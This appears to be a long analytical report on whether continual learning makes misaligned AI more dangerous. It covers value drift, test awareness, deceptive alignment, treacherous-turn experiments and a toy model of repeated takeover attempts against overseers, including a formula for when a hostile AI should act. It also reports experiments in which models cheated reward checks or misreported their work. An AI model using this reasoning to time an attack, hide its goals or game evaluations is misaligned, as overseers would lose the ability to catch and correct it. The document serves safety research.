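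The second is reflection. An agent that has learned to be helpful, honest and harmless will face cases where these aims conflict, and it may rank one above the others. It may also adopt a simpler principle that explains all its earlier values as special cases. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematisation, and compares it to a person with ordinary moral intuitions becoming a utilitarian. The new principle matches the old values in familiar cases but may depart from them elsewhere. It might lead an agent to care about animals as well as people, or to conclude that killing everyone would be a good way to end suffering. A learning system could keep such a conclusion after the session ended and build on it.

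Researchers disagree about how far this would go. An agent can think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and developers may train it not to ask. But some developers encourage the question. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reflect on its values and come to endorse them as its own.

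The third is spread between instances. Suppose one instance acquires a new goal and writes text reflecting that goal to a memory shared by many instances. Some of the instances that load the text adopt the goal and write more text like it. The essay cites safety researcher Alex Mallen's argument that some goals would spread better than others. An instance that wants long-term influence has a reason to shape later instances, while one that only wants to finish its task does not. The goals that spread best would therefore tend to be dangerous. Something like this already happens indirectly, as some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post text online that brings out the same persona in other chats.

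These processes could also build on one another. For example, an agent could pick up a bad habit at work, turn it into a general principle by reflection, and pass it on through shared memory. The case for all three is based mostly on reasoning and analogy, although researchers have begun to measure drift in experiments.

### If the goals are harmful from the start

All this is a reason to prefer fixed weights if a system has good goals, but fixed weights preserve harmful goals just as well. If both systems start with the same harmful goals, the constancy that Amodei described would keep every instance of the fixed system misaligned, while the learning system might change for the better.

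There is not much reason to expect continued learning to remove a harmful goal. A system doing ordinary work is rewarded for doing its job, so a harmful goal that never interferes with the job would not be penalised. Updates might gradually erase the goal by accident, as they might erase safety training, but they might equally leave it intact. A system that reflects on a conflict between a harmful goal and its kinder habits could settle on either. If Mallen is right, the spread of goals through shared memory favours the harmful one. Even if the goal faded in most instances, the few that kept it would have the strongest motive to pass it back to the rest.

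The two systems are identical before release, so tests at that stage either reveal the harmful goals in both, in which case the developer can hold both back, or miss them in both. The fixed system's advantage begins after release, when anything people notice about one instance is evidence about all the others. Engineers can run the same inputs through the same weights until the bad behaviour recurs, look for other inputs that cause it, and check whether a new version has removed it. When a learning system misbehaves, the copy responsible may differ from the others, and it may have changed again by the time anyone examines it.

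A fixed system is easier to test and correct only if it does something wrong that people notice in time. If it behaves well until it has a chance to do something irreversible, months of stable behaviour will only have made its developer more confident in the mistaken belief that it is safe.

Telling a model with fixed weights that it has behaved badly won't change its goals, so the developer has to train a replacement. A learning system could in principle receive further alignment training as soon as its overseers saw a problem, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists this as a possible benefit of continual learning. But the essay adds that a system good at learning skills may not be as good at learning values. Overseers can also correct only what they see, so a system with hidden goals might change its visible behaviour and keep the goals.

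A learning system can undo precautions that its developer took before release. For instance, the developer might have removed information about weapons or about its own monitoring methods from the training data. A fixed model can look up some of this information but can absorb only a limited amount within a session, whereas a learning system could gradually take in all of it. In the essay's words, safety measures lose their "last-mover advantage", because they are no longer the last thing to shape the system.

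### Whether tests can reveal harmful goals

A fixed system is easier to judge only if tests show how it behaves in real use. Evaluators can no longer assume this, because many models now recognise when someone is testing them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The lab Neo Research also found it in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of their American rivals within a few months.

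An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how six models behaved in tests and in similar situations in real use. The study looked at long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

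Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score. Telling it correctly what the test measured raised the score substantially, and giving it a false account lowered the score. This suggests that these models were misreading the tests, not hiding bad behaviour from their examiners. The result is still a problem for testing, because a model that understood exactly what its examiners wanted could behave that way whatever its own goals were.

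In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with an obvious way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across a set of such traps, but it still cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have a loophole.

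peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It need not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, since the added sentence told the model what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark. But if the result holds up, a developer who relied on the traps would have thought Fable 5.2 more honest than it was.

Evaluators cannot easily tell how often a model suspects it is being tested. They usually count how often it writes this suspicion down while reasoning. The safety-testing organisation Apollo Research found such written suspicions in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The newer model may have been less suspicious or may have written its suspicions down less often. OpenAI has described a model whose reasoning about how it would be graded became so elaborate that researchers struggled to say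 whether it thought it was in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

All of these models could recognise a test without learning during use, so fixed weights do not solve the problem, though they do stop it from getting worse after release. Evaluators can try many disguises for a test, and a fixed model without memory won't remember the earlier attempts. They can do the same with a learning system if they restore it to a saved state before each attempt, but the copies in use may keep getting better at spotting tests.

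### The case for letting systems keep learning

Some researchers dispute that fixed systems are safer. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that AI agents should never stop learning if they still receive a reliable measure of their performance after release. An agent's own actions alter its surroundings, outside conditions shift, people change their minds about what they want, and things happen that no training data included. A fixed agent therefore gets worse until someone retrains it, then starts getting worse again.

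They demonstrate this in a simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A controller with a fixed policy fails as the friction builds up, while one that continues to learn still works. They also describe a system at the ride-hailing company Lyft that learned from the outcome of each match between a driver and a rider, and brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Lyft's engineers acknowledged that an algorithm that updates itself is hard to trust, and they ran long trials, switching back and forth between policies, before using it everywhere.

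Behdin and colleagues argue that exhaustive testing in advance offers less protection than it seems to, because a fixed policy will either degrade dangerously or need people to intervene. This is a fair correction to the testing argument, because the probability *p* depends on the world as well as the weights, and the world can change after the weights are fixed. A model that was safe with the tools of 2026 might not be safe with those of 2028.

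The argument is weaker for a system with harmful goals, because it depends on a trustworthy measure of performance, and no such measure exists for an AI's goals. A system that wanted to deceive its overseers could score well on customer satisfaction for years. The degradation that worries Behdin and colleagues could even be a benefit. As security software and company procedures changed, a fixed hostile system would get worse at causing harm as well as at its job, except where it could catch up by reading about the changes within a session.

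Learning may also help overseers if the agent keeps its memories as text. Overseers can read those memories, and what the agent chooses to remember may reveal what it cares about. An honest agent with a good memory could better explain its past actions. These benefits would mostly disappear if the learning took place in the weights.

### Whether a misaligned system would choose to learn

A misaligned system might have its own reasons not to learn. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an improved version of an AI might have different goals, and that the original would then face the same danger from its successor that people face from AI. He disagrees with the usual assumption among people who worry about AI, which is that an AI able to improve itself would do so because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

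Developers might reward an AI for making paper clips, and it might end up valuing the act of bending metal, which was how it earned its rewards. If it then retrained itself using the same rewards, the improved version might discover that casting paper clips in moulds is more efficient, and end up valuing casting. The developers would be pleased, but the original AI would rather the metal were bent. Using the same rewards therefore doesn't guarantee the same goals. The AI couldn't copy its goals into the new version either, because they are spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to read. Exact copies would share its goals, but they would be rivals if each cared only about the metal that it bent itself.

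Salib argues that an AI's behavior depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, understand the risk of doing so, and ensure that an improved version keeps its goals. Salib expects it to understand the risk first, since most people can follow the argument but only a few can advance the state of the art in AI. Preserving goals should come last, because nobody has yet worked out how to do it. If so, an AI would put off improving itself until it had solved that problem, and progress would stall at around human level if the decision were left to AIs.

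Updating the weights during use is a modest form of self-improvement, so the argument also applies to the learning system. If that system wanted to protect its harmful goals, it might avoid experiences that could change them, which would make it more like the fixed system. It could still take notes, since these don't change its weights. But it may be unable to avoid such experiences, because its developer decides when to train it and on what. It could then only try to influence what the training reinforces.

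There is some evidence that models can consider how their actions during training might shape the behaviour of future models. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes did so during reinforcement learning. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce. In others it asked for an output to be left out of training or to receive a negative reward, and sometimes it considered the effect and went ahead anyway. One would not expect a model guarding a harmful goal to ask for a penalty, but such a model would also need the ability to work out what training will reinforce.

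Salib argues that an AI that feared a more capable successor would have reason to obstruct the people building one, perhaps by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code. Replacement is the main way to correct a fixed system, so a fixed system with harmful goals would have a motive to sabotage work on its successor.

### How the law treats systems that learn

Product safety law usually assumes that a product stays the same after sale. The European Union's AI Act makes some allowance for products that change, and its definition of an AI system covers those that adapt after deployment. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, however, changes from continued learning do not count as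 substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. Article 15 also requires safeguards against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

The United States has reached a similar arrangement for medical devices. In a 2019 discussion paper, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that the AI software it had approved was typically "locked", meaning that the software did not change with use and always gave the same result for the same input. Manufacturers generally had to apply again before making a significant change. The FDA proposed letting them instead submit a plan for future changes with the original application. Congress wrote such plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI in December 2024. A plan sets out the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and an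 assessment of their risks. For example, a company might get permission in advance to retrain its software for reading chest scans on images from new hospitals, provided that the software still detected a stated share of tumours.

Both approaches work best when a product has a narrow purpose and a clear measure of success. It is much harder to list in advance everything a general-purpose agent might learn. A change plan also only limits how far a system moves from what the regulator approved, so a system that already had harmful goals when it was approved could comply with its plan indefinitely.

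Goemans, Altman and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that current governance of general-purpose models relies too heavily on testing before release, when much of what a system can do may come from later additions. They warn that continual learning could make this problem worse, because a safe model might become unsafe through deliberate manipulation or by accidentally losing its safety training. They suggest monitoring systems after release, which the code of practice under the EU's AI Act already requires.

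Regulators could also limit how far a system may drift before it needs retesting, or require developers to log what it learns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes both but says neither is fully developed. For medical devices, Vokinger and colleagues have recommended running standard tests while the device learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that this won't work for general-purpose systems that learn separately from each user, because there would be far too many versions and tasks to test.

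In the interview with Douthat, Amodei raised the simpler possibility of making AI safe by not giving it continual learning at all. He was sceptical that countries would sign a treaty to that effect, but thought the idea was at least not "dead on arrival", partly because he doubts that AI needs continual learning.

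## Whether a harmful plan requires learning from mistakes

A hostile system that passes its tests and is deployed still has to carry out its plan. If the plan is complicated, something will probably go wrong, and a system that can't learn may then repeat the mistake. But this limits the harm only if the system needs practice to succeed and its overseers stop it before one of its attempts happens to work.

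### Why a plan might need practice

The agent in the earlier example wrongly thinks nobody reads the logs of its actions. If it tries something forbidden, an engineer might block it, assuming that the agent made an innocent mistake. A system that learns could conclude from this that somebody reads the logs. A fixed system without notes would start its next session with the same false belief and may well try the same thing again. It can adapt to surprises within a session, so a short plan might still work. But in a plan that takes months, it would lose what it had discovered at the end of each session.

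There are reasons to expect a harmful plan to meet many surprises. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a possible future in which AI can manage schemes only slightly more complicated than people can, because the world is too uncertain for anything more elaborate. Intelligence does not help much in predicting a chaotic system such as the weather. In business or politics, a clever new tactic works until other people recognise it and adapt, so an attacker has to keep finding new ones.

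Like Pope, Grace attributes humanity's power mainly to shared, accumulated knowledge rather than individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician. If this is right, a system somewhat smarter than any person could not develop a new weapon by reasoning alone. It would need a long series of experiments, each depending on what had gone wrong in the last. But Grace also expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, so the argument is less reassuring about a million copies of a system than about a single copy.

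Safety researchers often warn that humanity must get AI alignment right on the "first critical try". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that people can still learn from any failure that doesn't destroy them, including a failed takeover. An AI that never improves would therefore face better-informed opponents after each failed attempt.

### The treacherous turn

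The best-known argument that a hostile AI needs no practice comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In an excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines that driverless trucks crash and military drones hit civilians over several years, and each time smarter software reduces the accidents. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a new AI in an isolated environment. They release it because its behavior improves as it becomes more intelligent, and it then turns on them.

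In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, a weak AI cooperates because doing so serves its interests, whatever its goals are. Once it is strong enough to win, it acts on those goals without warning. Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". The plan requires foresight and one success, but no earlier failed attempts, and an early failure would expose it.

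Training may supply much of the foresight. People have written a great deal about how frauds, coups and break-ins succeed or fail, and a model can learn from those accounts without making the mistakes itself. It can also practise on harmless tasks. Carlsmith, discussing human efforts to align AI, notes that people landed on the Moon at the first attempt because they had worked on similar problems at lower stakes. Similarly, an AI that has spent its training writing software and managing long projects has practised skills that a harmful plan would use.

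However, the AI can't have practised the takeover itself. Ajeya Cotra observed in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) that developers cannot safely train an AI in situations where civilisation really is vulnerable, so no test can settle what it would do in them. For the same reason, the AI would have to rely on untested predictions about how such a situation would unfold.

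A treacherous turn also requires the AI to become stronger, which a fixed system could do without learning anything. As people came to rely on it, they might run more copies, give it access to more computers and let it manage more money. It would not need to remember that it was waiting. If its weights led it to cooperate when it was likely to lose and to strike when it was likely to win, each new session could apply the same rule to its current situation.

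How long it waited would depend on what it stood to lose. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk assumes that AI could take over very easily. If success is well short of certain, the AI also has to consider how bad failure would be and how much it could get by cooperating. A simple version of this calculation gives success a value *G*, cooperation a value *B* and a failed attempt a value *F*. An attempt with probability *p* of success is then worthwhile only if

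*p* > (*B* − *F*) / (*G* − *F*).

If success is worth 100 to the AI, cooperation 20 and failure 0, it should act once its chance of success exceeds 20%. If failure is worth −100, it should wait until that chance exceeds 60%. A system that cannot learn and has a 1% chance might therefore cooperate indefinitely, unless people gave it more power or it expected a rival to replace it. A system that learns has another reason to wait, because it can expect its skill to improve.

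Early hostile systems may not calculate so carefully. In an online discussion, *Can the AI afford to wait?*, one participant expected some systems to break out early whether or not it was rational. Another thought that any system with more than about a 5% chance of taking over would probably already be quite rational. If many systems decide separately when to act, the first to try will probably be one that overestimates its chances. Early attempts may therefore be weak, and it matters a great deal whether a system can learn from them.

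### An illustrative model

A simple model, created for this report, can illustrate how much learning from mistakes matters. Its numbers are invented, and it is not a forecast. A hostile system makes one attempt at a time, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If an attempt fails, the overseers catch it with probability *d* and shut the system down permanently. If they miss it, the system tries again.

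For a fixed system, *p* never changes. Let *P* be its chance of eventually succeeding. Either the first attempt succeeds, or it fails unnoticed and the system is back where it started. So

*P* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*P*,

which gives

*P* = *p* / (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)).

The learning system starts with the same *p*, but its chance of success doubles after each uncaught failure until it reaches 100%. If *p* is 1%, the next six attempts have chances of 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, and the eighth attempt is certain to succeed.

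| Chance that the first attempt succeeds (*p*) | Chance that overseers catch a failure (*d*) | Fixed system eventually succeeds | Learning system eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 6% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 77% |
| 60% | 50% | 75% | 80% |

In the first row, learning triples the danger but leaves it fairly low, because the overseers usually catch the system before it has learned much. The chance that they would miss seven failures in a row is less than 1%. In the second row that chance is about 70%, so the learner can usually keep trying until it succeeds, and most of its successes come before the eighth attempt. In the last row, the system is so capable at the start that learning adds only five percentage points to the danger.

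Learning therefore matters most when early attempts are weak and overseers seldom notice them. Doubling *p* is a generous assumption, but even slower learning matters under those conditions. If each uncaught failure multiplied *p* by only 1.1, the learner's chance of success in the second row would be about 40%, more than twice the fixed system's. In the first row it would be 2.2%, barely above the fixed system's 2.0%.

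The second row also shows that persistence can partly make up for an inability to learn. With a 1% chance at each attempt and overseers who miss 95% of failures, the fixed system eventually succeeds about one time in six. Better detection would make both systems less dangerous and narrow the gap between them.

### When the attempts are not independent

The formula treats each attempt by the fixed system as independent of the others. This is reasonable if failure is mostly bad luck, such as an engineer happening to look at the wrong moment, but not if the plan has a flaw that the system can't see. Suppose the 1% is the chance that the plan is sound, and that an unsound plan fails every time. A fixed system that keeps repeating the plan then has only a 1% chance of ever succeeding, even if nobody catches its failures.

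Remembering which plans had failed would help a lot. If the system could discard each failed plan and try a new one with its own 1% chance of success, its overall chance in the second row would return to 17%, without the system becoming more skilled. A notes file might be enough to keep track of the failures. Even a system without notes might vary its plans by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A real fixed system would probably fall between 1% and 17%, depending on how often its attempts shared the same flaw.

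The model also assumes that the overseers never improve. But they might repair a weakness after a failed attempt, even without finding out who had exploited it. Suppose each uncaught failure leads to a repair that halves the next attempt's chance of success. In the second row, the fixed system's overall chance then drops from 17% to about 2%. For the learning system, the halving exactly cancels the doubling, so its overall chance drops from 77% to 17%. Learning therefore makes a larger relative difference than before, because without it the chance of success falls after each failure.

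This depends on the failures leaving some trace, because otherwise the overseers have nothing to learn from and only the attacker can improve. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, includes this problem in a larger model of the contest between people and uncooperative AI. In the model, people and cooperative AI improve monitoring, which lets them find and fix misbehaviour. But they also accidentally produce some uncooperative AI, which spreads and gets better at avoiding detection. On EleutherAI's best guesses, about a quarter of AI labour ends up uncooperative, and small changes to the assumptions lead to a complete takeover. The group says it is very uncertain about several of the key numbers, including how effectively uncooperative behaviour spreads.

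### Many copies acting at once

A fixed system can make many attempts at once. In Cotra's scenario, a company releases hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of one model. If 100 copies each make an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The copies don't have to learn from one another, because they all act before anyone can respond.

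If every copy relies on the same plan, they will all succeed or fail together, so the chance that any of them succeeds is still 1%. Identical weights make shared flaws likely, but copies in different companies would face different defences, so a plan that failed at one company might work at another.

The copies would also have to act quickly. If overseers have only a 5% chance of catching each failure, the chance that they miss all 99 failures is about 0.6%. One discovery could end the whole effort, because all the copies have the same weights and the developer can withdraw them together. Many copies therefore add most to the danger when a single success does irreversible harm before the overseers react. If the attempts are spread over several weeks, more copies mainly give the overseers more chances to notice.

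Carlsmith distinguishes several ways AI systems could defeat humanity. A single system might be powerful enough to take over by itself. A group might coordinate to take over. Or many systems might each seize some power without coordinating, and people might be unable to cope with them all. Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly prevent any single system from ever having enough power, but that coordination between very capable systems would be harder to prevent, partly because people may need some AI systems to keep others in check.

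AI systems that weren't coordinating would probably need a trigger to act at the same time, such as a war or natural disaster that made many of them more likely to succeed. One system's rebellion could also encourage others to join in. Copies of a fixed model might respond alike because they have the same weights. If one system escapes in January and another in July, people have six months to deal with the first, but they may not cope if the escapes are days apart.

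Each copy could also handle one part of a plan that was too large for any single copy. But without a shared record, a copy that discovered a mistake could not warn the others. Copies that shared notes could warn each other, as agents did when they pooled their findings in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. They would then be more like the learning system than the fixed one.

### Whether deception has to be discovered by trial

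A treacherous turn depends on learning when to cooperate, when to conceal and when to act against overseers. If a system could learn this only by trying to deceive people and seeing what happened, it would probably get caught while it was still bad at deception. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has predicted a similar "sordid stumble", in which an AI with bad values reveals them before it becomes able to hide them.

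The first attempts to demonstrate a treacherous turn used very simple simulated worlds. *A toy model of the treacherous turn* (2016), by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes one based on the video game *The Legend of Zelda*. In it, an AI agent tries to collect hearts. A shopkeeper, who represents human overseers, owns a machine that makes hearts, and gives the agent one for each crystal it delivers. The agent would rather use the machine itself, so the shopkeeper surrounds the machine with ice and keeps a kill switch. But some of the crystals are also behind ice, and the bow the agent needs to reach them can kill the shopkeeper.

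Armstrong noticed that precautions make misbehaviour harder but also more serious. Without the ice and the switch, the agent could walk over to the machine and take what it wanted, but with them it has to kill the shopkeeper first. To succeed, it needs the bow and must know what the bow can do. The shopkeeper must also be unaware of the danger, and the agent must know this.

Michaël Trazzi later turned this into a working program, described in *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn*. Each episode lasted 200 steps. For the first 100, the agent's arrows killed the shopkeeper half the time, and it lost 10 points for each miss. It lost 100 points for using the machine while the shopkeeper was alive and gained one point for each heart. For the last 100 steps, the agent had a better bow that never missed. After about 2,000 episodes, the agent had learned to deliver crystals until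 it received the better bow, then kill the shopkeeper and take the hearts.

Trazzi's agent had learned this by trial and error, including many attacks on the shopkeeper. Trazzi conceded that it had neither modelled its supervisor nor concealed its intentions. One reader objected that an AI planning a real treacherous turn would predict the benefits of misbehaving before it misbehaved, and thought the program was closer to Goertzel's prediction. Another suggested treating the first 1,999 episodes as imagined by the agent. A more capable AI might learn from imagined episodes, but Trazzi's agent could not.

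Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues later found, in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), that this agent had only memorised an exact sequence of moves. If they changed anything, even its starting position, it failed completely. They then trained neural networks, which can cope with unfamiliar positions, on varied layouts. None discovered the treacherous turn. The networks stopped exploring once they had learned to collect the game's currency for the shopkeeper, although killing him would have earned them more.

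The researchers could still produce the behaviour by training it directly. In half the simulated worlds, the agent had no bow and earned rewards only for doing its job. In the other half, it had the better bow from the start and earned rewards only for killing the shopkeeper and using the machine. When agents trained this way received the bow partway through an episode, they switched behaviour as intended in 75% or 88% of episodes, depending on the version. Agents that learned by copying a scripted example did so in 89%.

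These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because the agents knew nothing about the world outside their grid. But they show that trial and error can be a poor way to discover a strategy that succeeds only after a long period of good behaviour, and that once an agent has learned the strategy in training, it can carry it out without learning anything more.

### Reasoning about the end of training

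A more capable system might work out the strategy by reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, called the result deceptive alignment. A model with its own goal behaves as its developers want during training because it expects them to change its goal otherwise. For this to happen, they argued, the model must care about what happens after its next update, understand that training is selecting for some other goal, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

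They illustrated the idea with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but it wants to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times. During the first two runs, its developers will change its goal to A if it goes to B. After that, its weights are fixed. If it goes to B on the first run, it reaches B once and then goes to A in the other four. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it can reach B in the other three. A robot that knows the rules can work this out without ever having tried to deceive anyone.

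The robot gains from deception only because the developers stop updating its weights. If they kept updating it after every run, it could reach B only once, with or without deception, because the first visit would change its goal. A hostile system that can't learn in use could therefore be more willing to act, because it would no longer risk losing its goals through an update, though it would still risk being switched off or replaced.

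Hubinger and colleagues thought that a model would be unlikely to discover by exploration that the threat of modification can end. It would have to infer this, or start out suspecting that training would not last forever. A model that couldn't tell whether training had ended might gamble. The robot's best policy would be to choose at random, going for B somewhat more than half the time.

But they did not regard continued updates as a reliable safeguard. An update after a failed deception might improve the model's planning instead of its goals, so that it stopped making detectable mistakes. A system with memory could also build on its earlier reasoning faster than updates corrected it. It might even infer that training was over from how much it remembered, if it had never accumulated so many memories before.

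Sceptics doubt that training would produce deceptive alignment. Each update improves a model's performance on its current training tasks, so it is unclear why training would favour a goal that the model could achieve only much later. This is a good reason to question how likely such a system is, but it matters less when comparing two systems that already have harmful goals, provided those goals are long-term enough to make waiting worthwhile.

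Cotra describes how ordinary training might teach a model to hide misconduct even if its developers were trying to make it safe. In the scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks and rewards it according to the judgements of human evaluators. The evaluators sometimes make mistakes, so honesty does not always earn the highest reward. For example, if the medieval Church had trained Alex, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding its belief that the Earth goes round the Sun. Cotra therefore expected Alex to learn to "play the training game", which means doing whatever earns the most reward, including appearing honest and obedient.

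Magma could hire better evaluators or penalise the deceptions it found. Cotra thought these measures would make Alex behave well in everyday situations, but would also teach it to judge more carefully what its evaluators could detect. Alex would already have learned from many small cases in training that what matters is what the evaluators believe, so it would not need to learn this by getting caught in a takeover attempt.

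Cotra made some large assumptions, including that Magma would build the most powerful model it could and take only basic precautions against a takeover. Magma also keeps training Alex after releasing it. If Magma instead fixed Alex's weights at release, Alex would keep the habit of playing the training game, but its copies could not improve through further training on their own work. They might still help train a more capable successor.

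A system could therefore acquire a general strategy of deception without learning during use. It seems less likely that it could know in advance all the particular facts that Armstrong's agent needed, such as what its overseers know at a given moment. It could discover some of these within a session, but others might take months of observation. A learning system, or a fixed system with good notes, would have an advantage in gathering those facts.

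### How a line of models can learn when no instance does

When developers catch a model misbehaving, they usually try to train the behaviour out of the next version. The failure makes people safer if this training removes the harmful goals, but if it removes only the behaviour that revealed them, the next version may be harder to catch. So a line of models can learn from its failures even though each version's weights stay fixed in use.

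Armstrong described how this could happen without any initial desire to deceive. Suppose an agent works faster when it is slightly rude, but the shopkeeper treats rudeness as a warning sign and shuts down rude agents. Since polite agents get less done, the most successful designs are those whose rudeness the shopkeeper can't detect, and the shopkeeper keeps copying them. Over many generations, selection favours better and better concealment, which could later hide something much worse than rudeness. Armstrong assumes that large random changes produce the new designs and that the overseer always misses some of what matters. Developers who study a failure and deliberately change the training might do better.

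Cotra made a similar prediction about a failed takeover attempt. The easiest response would be to give Alex a large negative reward and train it on similar situations until it stopped making such attempts. Cotra thought this would probably select for patience. Alex would learn to avoid attempts that people could punish afterwards, which would not include successful ones.

The illustrative model can represent this with a small change. Suppose that overseers catch every failure, retire the AI model and train a successor, and let *d* now stand for the chance that this removes the harmful goals. If it doesn't, the successor is twice as likely to succeed as its predecessor. The calculation is then the same as for the learning system. If the first AI model has a 1% chance of success and each replacement has a 50% chance of removing the harmful goals, the chance that some model eventually succeeds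 is 6%. If each replacement has only a 5% chance of removing them, that figure rises to 77%, even though overseers catch every failure.

A hostile system might even be willing to fail. Bostrom suggests that an AI could accept being shut down if it expected its developers to give the next system similar goals. It might also malfunction in a way that reassured them, so that they trusted its successor more. This would require it to predict what they would conclude and build next. It would also have to care whether its goals were achieved after its shutdown, and Salib's argument about successors is a reason for it to doubt that they would share those goals.

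A series of models usually learns more slowly than a system that updates itself during use, because each lesson takes effect only in a new version. The delay can be short, as it is with Cursor's Composer. But the developer still decides what goes into the training and can test each version before releasing it. This gives people a chance to interrupt the process, which they would not have if a system learned entirely by itself.

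Developers can also recheck old models, because their weights stay fixed. EleutherAI recommends keeping every model and retesting it as detection methods improve. If new tests keep finding more misbehaviour in an old model, the earlier tests must have missed it, and current tests are probably missing some in newer models too. If better tests stop finding anything new, developers have more reason to think they have found most of the misbehaviour.

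## Experiments on what changes when an agent can learn

How much learning adds to the danger of a hostile system depends on how fast the system improves after a failure. The calculations about repeated attempts relied on an assumed rate, such as a chance of success that doubles each time. Researchers can instead measure the effect of learning by giving one model different ways of keeping its experience and comparing what it does. Most such studies start with a well-behaved model and look for harm that learning causes, so they provide only indirect evidence about hostile systems.

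### Feedback within a session

A model with fixed weights and no notes can still learn from a failure that remains in its context window. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this was enough to make honest models cheat. The experiments used four OpenAI models that are now long out of date (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini), all trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. In one task, the model had a checklist of unfinished research jobs that it could no longer complete. It could earn a high reward only by editing the checklist to make the user think it had done the work.

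After each low-scoring attempt, the researchers showed the model its reward and asked it to reflect on how to do better. The model made its next attempt in the same context window, so it could reread everything it had tried and thought. The series ended when the model succeeded or ran out of attempts.

GPT-4o mini never cheated successfully in 10,000 attempts, each starting with an empty context. With feedback and reflection, it cheated successfully in about 2% of 512 series. For the other three models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%, and the more capable models tended to need fewer rounds.

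The number of tries can't explain the difference. None of the 10,000 separate attempts succeeded, so each one probably had less than a 0.03% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in ten separate attempts would then be below 0.3%, so feedback probably made even the weakest model at least six times as likely to find the trick.

The tasks made learning to cheat easier than usual. Only cheating earned a high reward, so every low score pushed the model towards it, whereas most real work also rewards honest effort. Reflection alone never led to success on the most serious task, in which the model could rewrite the code that calculated its own reward.

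A hostile system with fixed weights could also use this kind of feedback, but when the session ended it would lose what it had learned unless it had kept notes.

Newer models show the same pattern when their memory carries over from one task to the next. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on Wordle, a word-guessing game, in a setting where they could cheat by finding the hidden solution. Each model played 20 series of ten games and kept its memory throughout each series. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they discovered the cheat. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never cheated in this version of the game.

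So finding the cheat was the slow part, and a model with memory had to find it only once. The same would apply to a hostile agent looking for a gap in a company's security, except that the company might close the gap after the first intrusion, which Wordle's designers did not do.

Feedback can also mislead. *COBALT* (2026) gave models programming problems along with test cases, some of them wrong. The models could rewrite only their own code, whereas in the earlier benchmark ImpossibleBench they can also alter the tests. Even the latest models were sensitive to the wrong tests, and in a considerable number of cases they exploited the faulty feedback and moved away from what the user wanted. A hostile system would face the same difficulty, since it would not get reliable feedback on its failures. Overseers who controlled what such a system saw after a failed attempt might even be able to teach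 it the wrong lesson.

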